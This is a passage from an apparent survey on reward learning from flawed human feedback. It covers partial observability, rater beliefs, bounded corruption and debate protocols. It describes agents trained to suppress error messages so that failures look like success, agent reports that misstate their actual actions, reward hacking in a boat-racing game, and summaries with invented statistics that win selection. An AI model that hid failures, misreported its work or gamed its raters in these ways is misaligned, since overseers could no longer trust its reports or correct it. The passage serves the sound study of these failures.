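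A standard reward model can even get the order of people's preferences wrong. Suppose raters compare a short explanation (A), a long worked solution (B), and a copy of B with an arithmetic slip (C). They choose A over B 55% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, since few notice the slip without B beside it. When they compare B and C directly, the slip is obvious, and they choose B 95% of the time. All three majorities are consistent with A being best and C worst. But when the developer fits the formula to equal numbers of each comparison, A scores about 1.06, B 1.43 and C 0. The reward model ranks B first because raters preferred it to C by such a wide margin when the slip was easy to see, and it predicts that people will choose A over B only 41% of the time.

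With only three responses, the developer could avoid this by trusting the majority on each pair and ignoring the fitted scores. But reward models are meant to score the millions of responses that nobody has compared, and majorities help there only when they form a chain, such as $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$, which suggests $a$ over $c$. To score a new response, the developer has to assume that people would judge it for the same reasons that drove their choices in the old comparisons.

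## Rater knowledge: feedback on outcomes the rater cannot fully see

Even a rater with clear, stable preferences can reward the wrong behaviour if they don't know what happened. An AI agent that sets up software may run hundreds of commands, while the person rating it reads a short log. When that person compares two agents, they are comparing what they think each agent did, which may differ from what it actually did.

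Standard reward learning assumes that the rater observes everything that matters. Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the learner (the system that infers the reward) has an accurate model of what the rater saw and what they believed about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what goes wrong when raters see only part of what happened, and how much of the resulting error a learner could correct with an accurate model of their beliefs.

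### What training learns from a partial view

Let $s$ be everything that happens while an agent performs a task, and let the return $G(s)$ be the total value of $s$ to the rater. An observation function $O$ turns $s$ into what the rater sees, $O(s)$. Different events can produce the same observation. For example, a program may be missing from a log because the agent never tried to install it, or because the agent tried, failed and suppressed the error message.

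The rater fills the gap with a belief. $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability they give to $s$ after seeing $o$, and the belief matrix $B$ lists these probabilities for every observation and every possible course of events. The rater then values an observation at its expected return,

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and chooses between two observations by the noisy-rationality formula, with these expected returns in place of the true ones. A developer who fits the usual formula to unlimited choices of this kind will infer, up to a constant, the return

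$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (B \cdot G)(O(s)).$$

The learned reward measures how good events look to the rater, and training makes the system pursue it. The model of raters is generous because it assumes they have consistent values and calculate expectations correctly, so Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

### Hiding failures and showing off successes

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works, which happens half the time, and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the rater dislikes having errors hidden.

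When only the drivers appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5). The rater therefore values this log at −2, higher than the −4 they give to a visible failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |
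| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that hides its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the best available behaviour would, and the rater overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require any intent on the system's part. Training would select honest logging only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

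Making raters more suspicious can also train the wrong behaviour. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the log from stopping at −4.4. The same rater values trying CUDA and showing any failure at −2.5 on average, so training selects the attempt. No level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour here, because trying CUDA and hiding any failure always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same log when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds.

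The pointless attempt is a case of overjustification, in which the system gives up real value and the rater underestimates its performance less. In a cleaner case, an agent installs the programming language Python (worth 1 point) and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. NumPy adds 5 points if it works, again half the time, and a failure costs 1. By default the log shows only errors, so it doesn't mention a successful installation. The agent can ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but costs the rater a point of annoyance. If the rater gives NumPy only a 10% chance of being there when the log doesn't mention it, installing it with the default log looks worth 0.75 on average, although its true value is 3. Installing it with the detailed log is worth 2.5 and looks like 2.5, so training selects that option.

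A more trusting rater makes the problem worse. If the log doesn't mention NumPy and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance it is installed, an agent that stops after installing Python gets 5.5 points, including most of the credit for a package it never tried to install. Installing NumPy quietly can't score better than stopping at any level of trust, because a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping, while an attempt risks a visible failure.

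Lang and colleagues show that sometimes no rule for choosing would let raters avoid this. In their example, the best action usually looks identical to a mediocre one but occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome, which the mediocre action never does. Raters can't reward the best action without rewarding the mediocre one at least as much.

They also prove that if the rater's observations depend on events without any randomness, and training settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, then that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a behaviour looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected behaviour looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so its gap is larger than the best one's, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem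 follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't quantify the harm, but it gives developers two specific failures to look for.

A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would be right on average even without seeing everything the agent did. For example, they would know that this agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures, so they would value a silent log at −5. But training keeps changing the agent, so a rater's knowledge of it can easily go out of date.

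### What a learner can recover if it knows the rater's beliefs

The rater's beliefs don't have to be accurate for the feedback to be useful, because a learner that knows them can correct for them. In the NumPy example, the suspicious rater values the silent log at 1.5. The learner can work out from logs that leave no room for doubt that stopping after Python is worth 1. If it also knows that the rater gives a 10% chance to a quiet success, the value $x$ of that success must satisfy

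$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times x = 1.5,$$

so $x = 6$, which is correct. The learner now prefers the quiet installation.

The calculation is sensitive to the 10% figure. A learner that assumed 20% would get $x = 3.5$ and mistakenly go back to the detailed log, and any assumed figure above 12.5% causes the same mistake. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that correct beliefs would have identified it. How small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on the case, and the example suggests that there is little room for error when the rater considers the true explanation unlikely.

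Their general result describes everything that remains unknown when the learner knows the beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. A return $\tilde G$ fits all the rater's choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a harmless constant. The set $\ker B$ contains the changes in value that cancel out in the rater's expectation for every observation. The set $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the changes that can arise from adding up a reward for each moment, as returns do. If only the zero change belongs to both, the learner can recover the return, as it can with NumPy.

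Noisy observations need not make a rater's feedback ambiguous. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the rater's screen shows the wrong one a third of the time. A rater who knows this, and starts out thinking the outcomes equally likely, values the two screens at 0 and 1. The learner then has two equations to solve for the two outcome values. Ambiguity arises when different events always look the same to the rater.

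In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the values of the two cases. A reward that gives a huge bonus for success with the messages off, and a matching penalty for success with them on, fits every choice and encourages the agent to switch them off. In the paper's experiments with a simulated rater, a learner with the correct beliefs still hid failures when CUDA worked half the time. It found the best behaviour in the other three settings, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck.

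Lang and colleagues describe a much worse case, a choice among three actions where the feedback is consistent with a reward that ranks the worst one highest. Suppose action A is worth −10, B is worth 5 and C is worth 10, and the rater can't tell A from C. A rater who thinks the two equally likely will value either one at 0, but would do the same if A were worth 10 and C were worth −10. A learner that settles on these swapped values will choose A, and more comparisons would not correct it. Ordinary training, which ignores the rater's beliefs, would at least have chosen B. Knowing the rater's beliefs can therefore make the outcome worse unless the learner also has a safe way to choose among the rewards that fit the feedback, a problem the paper leaves open.

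### Modelling the beliefs of real people

Nobody could write down the belief matrix for a real task, because it has an entry for every possible course of events and people don't form beliefs in that much detail. Someone who reviews a program has a view about whether it works and whether it is secure, but not about every state of the computer's memory.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes both events and beliefs in terms of features that people care about. Let $\lambda(s)$ list the features that events $s$ really have, and $\varepsilon(o)$ the features that the rater believes are present after seeing $o$. If the rater's values are a list of weights $w$, the true return is $w \cdot \lambda(s)$ and the rater's judgment is $w \cdot \varepsilon(o)$. The belief model is complete if the judgments determine the returns. In other words, any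 permissible change $v$ in the weights that leaves all the judgments alone must leave all the returns alone too:

$$v \cdot \varepsilon(o) = 0 \ \text{ for all } o \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \cdot \lambda(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } s.$$

Suppose a working program is worth 10 points and a security hole subtracts 30. A rater gives a long program 10 points, unaware that it has a hole. If raters never notice holes in any program, their scores are compatible with any weight on security, and the model is incomplete. Now add a short program that works but has a hole the rater can see, which they score at −20. The learner can infer from the short program that a hole subtracts 30 points, and if it knows that the rater missed the hole in the long program, it can correct that program's score to −20 as well.

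The learner still has to know what the rater noticed. The paper relaxes this requirement with a covering model, roughly a model flexible enough to reproduce any combination of returns and judgments that the rater's true beliefs could produce. A covering model that is also complete leads to the same inferences as the true model. Extra features make it easier to cover what the rater might believe, but they make completeness harder to achieve because they add weights that the judgments may not determine.

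The proposal is to take the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The developer would fit a simple scoring rule to the model's representation of what the rater saw, then apply the same rule to its representation of everything that happened. This assumes that such models represent the concepts people care about linearly. It also assumes that the model represents the rater's observations much as the rater understands them. If the model represents the security hole in the long program but the rater missed it, the rater's approval would wrongly count as evidence that people don't mind security holes. The paper sketches three ways to bring the model's representation closer to the rater's understanding, in the hope that a covering model will be easier to find than the rater's values.

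Developers can't infer the missing beliefs from choices alone, for the same reason that they can't separate a person's aims from their mistakes that way. The rater in the CUDA example valued the silent log at −2 because they thought a hidden failure 50% likely and disliked having information withheld. Someone who thought a hidden failure 60% likely and didn't mind the withholding would also value the log at −2. Developers could ask raters what they think happened, but raters' answers would differ and would change as the raters learned more about the agent.

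### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Raters' beliefs about what an agent will do next can also matter, even when the raters have seen everything it has done so far. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the trained car will drive less well than the one the rater saw on video, a preference for the cliff road may lead it to drive off the edge.

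Their formula scores a clip by how good each action would be if the agent then behaved as the rater expects, rather than by the clip's total reward. The ideal expectation is the one that leads to the best agent training could produce from the available clips, though that agent may be far from perfect. Under idealized conditions, including noiseless choices between single steps, misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this upper bound is a hundred times the misjudgment.

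In a simulated grid with a cliff, agents mostly scored best when the simulated rater had accurate expectations of how they would act. An agent with 50% random noise in its actions scored −7.4 on average when the rater knew about the noise, and −8.5 when the rater assumed there was none. But with 10% noise, the agent scored higher when the rater assumed there was none (3.1) than when the rater knew about it (1.5).

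Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's choices depend on such expectations. They recruited 259 people online to help improve a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

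People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

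So a short video can shift preferences between clips that haven't changed. It is less certain that beliefs about the car's abilities caused the shift. Participants' written comments showed that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car, but watching a crash might also make anyone more cautious about driving in general. The filtering also removed more than two fifths of the participants. Beliefs seem to affect feedback, which gives developers a reason to model them, but they are harder to model if they can change within minutes.

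### Long agent runs

It is often reasonable to assume that raters see everything that matters in a short answer to a factual question, at least if they can check the facts. The assumption is usually false for an agent that works for an hour. *Atlas* (2026) reports a user study of a research tool in which runs lasted 84 minutes on average and involved about 170 artifacts, such as retrieved papers and notes. Few raters would read all of that, so many would rely on the agent's own summary.

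*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. The final report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. These low figures aren't alarming in themselves, since sessions averaged roughly 65 actions and a good summary should leave out most of them. It is more worrying that the figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't use the report's coverage as a warning sign.

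The further the agent's actions had departed from its original plan, the more closely its reports also resembled that plan. Lang and colleagues set aside cases like this, where an AI system tells people directly how its work turned out. When the agent writes the report, training can change what raters see as well as what the agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how often the reports were false. Their automated check agreed with hand coding on only 55 of 99 claims, and they drew no conclusions from it.

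Raters can still miss an agent's errors when they have the full record of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve technology workers to supervise a web-browsing agent, with its steps and screenshots available. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence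 of specific faults.

*AgentGUI* (2026), however, reports that a better viewer raised eight users' accuracy from 80% to 93% on questions about an agent's run. But those questions told users what to look for, and answering them is easier than noticing an unexpected problem. Together, these small studies suggest that better displays can help raters find out what happened, but not that raters will think to ask about it.

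Automated raters can have even less information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a model uses only the instruction and the final screenshot to judge whether an agent completed its task. The training method corrects for the judge's error rates, but such a correction cannot distinguish a run that deleted a file along the way from one that didn't if both end on the same screen.

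Developers could also examine a random sample of runs in full, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing complete observations, which take more work, with partial ones. In the CUDA example, raters might learn from a few thorough checks that a silent log nearly always means a hidden failure, which would be enough for honest logging to earn more reward than hiding errors. But the same lesson would be harmful where the agent ought to stop after installing the drivers, because raters would punish it for a failure that never happened. To reward that agent correctly, raters would have to find out what it did in that particular run.

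## Bounded corruption: assuming that only a limited share of feedback is wrong

A developer needs a model of a rater's biases or beliefs to correct for them, and good models are hard to get. The alternative is to leave the mistakes unexplained and assume only that they make up a limited share of the feedback. Under this assumption, called bounded corruption, the errors can follow any pattern within that limit, including the most harmful one.

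The limit can apply to the share of wrong judgments, the size of each error or the total error. Suppose raters grade 1,000 answers from 0 to 1, and a system picks the answer with the highest grade.

| What is limited | Example | Largest error in the average grade | Most the system can lose by picking the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong grades | At most 10 grades are wrong, by any amount | 0.01 | 1 |
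| Size of each error | Every grade is within 0.05 of the truth | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Total error | The errors add up to at most 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

If only ten grades are wrong, the average grade is still accurate, but a system that picks the highest-graded answer can fail completely, because a single worthless answer with a grade of 1 may be the one it picks. Limiting the size of each error does protect the system. If every grade is within 0.05 of the true value, the chosen answer is overrated by at most 0.05 and the best answer is underrated by at most 0.05, so the chosen answer is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

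### Limits on the size of each error

A limit on the size of errors would be very useful, but it is often implausible. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common model in which a rating equals the item's true value plus an unknown bias specific to that item and random noise. Averaging removes only the noise, so a large enough bias gives a worse option the higher average rating.

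Ji and colleagues assume that the bias, whatever its size, preserves the order of the options on average, because they think a real rater's bias should not hide which option is best. In their example, raters with strong opinions give an option of true value $r$ an average rating of $r^2$. The best option still gets the highest rating, but a system that relies on the ratings can choose wrongly when outcomes are uncertain. An option worth 0.6 gets an average rating of 0.36, while an option with an even chance of being worth 0 or 1 gets 0.5, which is also its expected value.

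In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming a limit on the size of errors, but rejected it because all their examples violate it. In one example, a system trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score but lost every race. Few of the things a boat could do produce errors like this, but the errors are as large as they can be.

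### Corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit how many situations have a wrong reward. In their model, an agent moves between states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent receives

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can change the reward in any way. The agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards and how they are corrupted.

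If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. As in the earlier argument about yes-or-no questions, the proof pairs any world with a second one that looks the same to the agent. The second world replaces each true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and changes the corruption functions so that the agent receives the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can only do better in one by doing worse in the other.

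In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Unless the robot knows something about where errors occur, it has no reason to trust the reward for baking cakes more than the reward for showering, even though avoiding the shower and baking cakes would seem sensible to us.

The paper addresses this by assuming that certain states are safe, meaning their rewards are always correct, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. A safe state might be the laboratory where engineers built the robot and checked its sensors.

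This assumption alone does not guarantee that an agent will do well. Suppose a robot can stay in any of ten rooms for as long as it likes. The rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1, and at most two of these are wrong. The robot settles in the room that shows 1. But the true rewards of the top and bottom rooms might be swapped, in which case the robot gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can happen even to an agent that knows about corruption and treats observed rewards only as evidence. Such an agent still has to prefer some room, and it cannot tell from its observations whether that room is one of the two corrupt ones.

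### Cross-checking from other states

The robot learns a room's reward only while standing in that room. If something in the shower corrupts its sensor, every reading it gets about the shower is corrupt. It could do better by asking about the shower from somewhere else, such as the kitchen.

Suppose the robot can measure the value of both rooms from either room, and at most one room corrupts the readings taken there. In both rooms, it reads 0 for the shower and 1 for the kitchen. If either value were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can trust both values. If it could measure each room only from inside, it would still read 0 for the shower and 1 for the kitchen, but either reading could be wrong. The robot could rule out only the case where both are.

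In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 3$, seven states are enough, because at most three give a wrong reward and at least four give the true one. If the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state itself, the condition holds only if the state is safe or $q = 0$.

Everitt and colleagues suggest two sources of feedback that could meet this condition. A supervisor could carefully evaluate any situation while the agent is in the laboratory, or the agent could learn from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mostly provides information about states the person can reach from where they are.

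The limit of $q$ corrupt states makes sense for faulty sensors, because a fault in the shower affects readings taken there, whatever they are about. According to the paper, human irrationality and misjudgment probably need different assumptions. A supervisor who misunderstands relative risk will misjudge the same medical summaries wherever the agent is when it asks, so asking from seven places produces the same mistake seven times.

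An agent without cross-checks can reduce the damage by not insisting on the highest reward. The paper analyses quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If the agent can stay in any state it chooses and good states are common (at least half have a true reward of at least 0.5, and so on for other levels), the best threshold limits the average regret per step to

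$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. The method works because a random choice among many good states is unlikely to hit one of the few corrupt ones. It would be much less useful for a hard problem where correct answers are rarer than convincing wrong ones.

### Errors that shrink over time

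A limit on total error suits feedback that arrives over many rounds. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a duelling bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly shows a user two options and sees which one the user picks. The user's choices follow noisy rationality with an added error. In round $t$, the user picks $a$ over $a'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\mu(a) - \mu(a') + c_t\big), \qquad |c_t| \le C\,t^{\rho-1},$$

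where $\mu$ is the option's value and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the errors shrink. If $\rho = 1$, they need not shrink at all. If $\rho = 0.5$, the limit falls to a tenth of its starting value by round 100 and a hundredth by round 10,000. Within the limit, the error can depend on the options shown and on everything that happened before. The total error over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^\rho$.

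Regret here adds up how far the options shown fall short of the best one. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case it grows at least as fast as

$$d \cdot \max\big(\sqrt{T},\, T^{\rho}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the options vary. They also give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if it knows $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.5 or less, the errors don't change the rate, since regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable anyway. Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, while $T^\rho$ is 1,000 for $\rho = 0.75$. At $\rho = 1$ the learner may never settle on a good option.

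Errors that fade on a known schedule may be no easier to handle than errors that can occur at any time, since the lower bound for them has the same order as earlier bounds for arbitrary errors with the same total. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint, because the earlier results concern other kinds of options and let an adversary reverse the user's choice outright. In their model, an error of 0.2 only moves an even choice from 50% to 55%.

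The premise that raters improve is less well supported than the mathematics. The paper cites four works for the claim that people's feedback gets better as they interact with a system, but it later lists two of them among studies that assume users' estimates of their own preferences improve. The premise is reasonable for someone using a music service, who hears each song and finds out whether they like it. But a rater who approves a false medical claim usually never learns that it was false, so they can't learn from the mistake. Fatigue could even make raters less accurate. Their task also gets harder if the system being trained improves faster than they do.

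### When the share of errors is unknown

The algorithm for shrinking errors needs to know $\rho$, which developers rarely do. Sriraman and colleagues give an example from imitation learning where not knowing the error rate makes two experts indistinguishable. Suppose records of a customer service expert show a refund in 60% of cases and a replacement in 40%, and all the cases are alike. The expert may always give refunds, with 40% of the records wrong. Or the expert may deliberately offer a replacement a quarter of the time, with 20% of the records wrong and all of those showing a replacement. Refunds would then also appear in $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ of the records.

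More records would not help, and neither would knowing that at most 40% of them are wrong, because both explanations satisfy that limit. If customers are much better off with refunds, a system that accepts the second explanation will serve a quarter of them badly. Sriraman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the errors are spread over many actions.

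The learner also needs more feedback if a cautious developer assumes a higher limit on the error rate. If no wrong action attracts more than a tenth of the errors, raising the assumed limit from 50% to 80% multiplies the number of rounds in the guarantee by about 14.

A stated error rate also needs a unit, since a rate that is modest per step can make recordings of long tasks nearly useless. Sriraman and colleagues trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher's output. At each token (a small piece of text), the teacher had a 20% chance of making its first error, after which it produced only noise. Models that copied recorded demonstrations learned nothing, while models trained with the researchers' method reached perfect accuracy. In that method, the teacher responds to the student's own attempts and the learner takes the noise rate as given.

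### Debate when an unknown share of human answers is wrong

Developers who rely on debate also need human error to be limited. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent trained through debate is safe to use for the company's own AI research. The agent could get a small share of its outputs wrong, since the company would use it only where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. To show that the share is small, the company would have to show that the human judges, and any model that imitates them, have limited systematic error.

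Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They restrict the agent to questions about AI research, where moral and emotional bias should matter less, but they still expect reasoning failures. Irving, a co-author, explains in a comment that debate is a shortcut for an enormous computation in which people would judge every argument and counterargument. If people are systematically biased, that computation could reach the wrong conclusion, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would then be wrong too. Irving is particularly concerned about research on AI safety itself, since people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

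Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate protocol that tolerates some of these errors. It assumes that the human judgment oracle, the mathematical stand-in for a person answering questions, is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$, but nobody needs to know which ones.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule $R$ that marks certain questions, with

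$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[R(x) = 1\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Whenever the debate calls for a human answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, and she could win only because people answer certain questions wrongly. Those questions make up at most a share $\varepsilon$, so Bob can mark them and put in the right answers. But if Alice's statement is true and her argument depends on a few answers, a dishonest Bob can mark those and put in wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument that survives errors on any share $\varepsilon$ of questions.

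The protocol therefore protects against false claims by giving up on some true ones, which may be acceptable. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that we should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if a single piece of evidence changed.

Bob's rule covers far too many questions to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer as it comes up. The judge can test Cliff on a random sample of questions from $\mu$ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff has to know from the start which answers will matter later in the debate. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob could then use only rules that he can describe efficiently.

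### Can anyone measure the share?

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could determine $\varepsilon$ experimentally. Many of the questions people would have to answer in these debates have no available correct answers to check theirs against.

Wei Dai also questions which arguments could survive Bob's rule. If the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and the oracle answers such questions about all programs, the questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can mark all of them. The same could happen with ordinary questions. If $\mu$ covers a million equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers, which is more than most arguments use.

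Irving doesn't take up this second point in the reply, but counting errors differently would help with it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single AI system, requires a computation whose result stays the same if a share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers it uses changes. Nobody can then corrupt a whole argument while staying within the limit. If the system misreports more than that share, random checks are likely to catch it. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the chance that ninety checks miss every false report is below 1%. But the checks compare the system's reports with what people would say, so they can't reveal people's own mistakes, which the 5% margin would also have to cover.

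Irving offers two answers on how to measure $\varepsilon$. The first is to put more resources into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and compare the results with ordinary answers. This would help if we also knew $\mu$, which Irving says is hard to determine. The comparison would reveal mistakes that come from haste or lack of expertise, but not those that the experts share, such as optimism about their own field's methods.

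The second answer is to set $\varepsilon$ near the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", but expects developers to need it for many safety settings. The resulting value may be lower than the rate at which people actually err. If progress stops at 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee no longer holds, and developers could not tell this from the procedure.

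Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, and many of these mistakes are close to random, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Irving's proposal allows for this, since it applies $\varepsilon$ only to errors in unknown places, and Irving hopes to handle the others by different means. As developers learn more about when people err, $\varepsilon$ has to cover a smaller share.

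### Evidence on actual error rates

Most of the available error rates come from questions with known or agreed answers, and they vary widely. In the studies described earlier, annotators judging clear sentence pairs were wrong about 6% of the time, while people supervising a web-browsing agent were wrong over 80% of the time on one task. No single $\varepsilon$ describes both tasks, and neither task resembles judging a step in an argument about AI safety.

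Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where developers can compare people's judgments with the truth. This doesn't take many questions. If people make no mistakes on 300 questions drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that their error rate on such questions is below about 1%. If they make no mistakes on ten, we can say only that it is below about 26%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases its experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. That can be enough to compare ways of running a debate, but not to establish a low error rate across science.

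Buhl and colleagues warn that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. For those questions, they suggest looking for known biases, but this would miss biases nobody has identified yet. They leave open how low the systematic error has to be. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge.

Even an accurate figure would apply only to the kind of questions used to measure it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires a stricter limit for its protocol, in which a person questions an AI system and accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. The chance that a check passes a false claim must stay below the limit after every possible conversation, because the system's answers can influence what the person asks next. A low average error rate would not be enough, because if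 people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer them towards questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%.

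## Stable errors: whether a bound on mistakes survives training against the rater

A developer may measure how often raters are wrong and find an acceptably low error rate. That rate applies to the outputs the raters saw, but training changes what the system outputs. To keep relying on the rate, the developer must assume that errors are stable, meaning that raters are wrong about the trained system's outputs no more often than about the original ones. This assumption is risky because training rewards whatever raters approve of, including bad outputs they approve of by mistake.

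### Natural and induced distributions

In the debate proposal that lets people be wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, Irving points out that the share could be measured over either the natural distribution $\mu$ of questions people normally receive or the induced distribution $\nu$ of questions that reach them once the debaters have learned to play well. People can have a low error rate on $\mu$ and still be wrong about most questions from $\nu$.

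The same distinction applies to any system that learns from approval. Let $E$ be the set of outputs that raters misjudge. The developer has measured $\mu(E)$, the share of ordinary outputs in this set, but needs to know $\nu(E)$, the share after training. If training makes no output more than $k$ times as likely as before, then

$$\nu(E) \le k\,\mu(E).$$

With an error rate of 1% and $k = 5$, raters are wrong about at most 5% of the trained system's outputs. With $k = 100$, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

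### How 1% becomes most of the output

Suppose a system summarizes medical studies and raters score the summaries from 0 to 10. They score 99% of the summaries correctly, and none of these deserves more than a 9. The other 1% get a 10 because they contain an invented statistic that makes them look authoritative. The developer has the system write $n$ summaries for each request and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. The chosen summary contains an invented statistic if any of the $n$ does, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

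| Summaries written per request | Chance that the chosen one has an invented statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The raters are as competent as before and would still misjudge only 1% of unselected summaries. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without the extra summaries, because the system can learn to invent a statistic in every summary.

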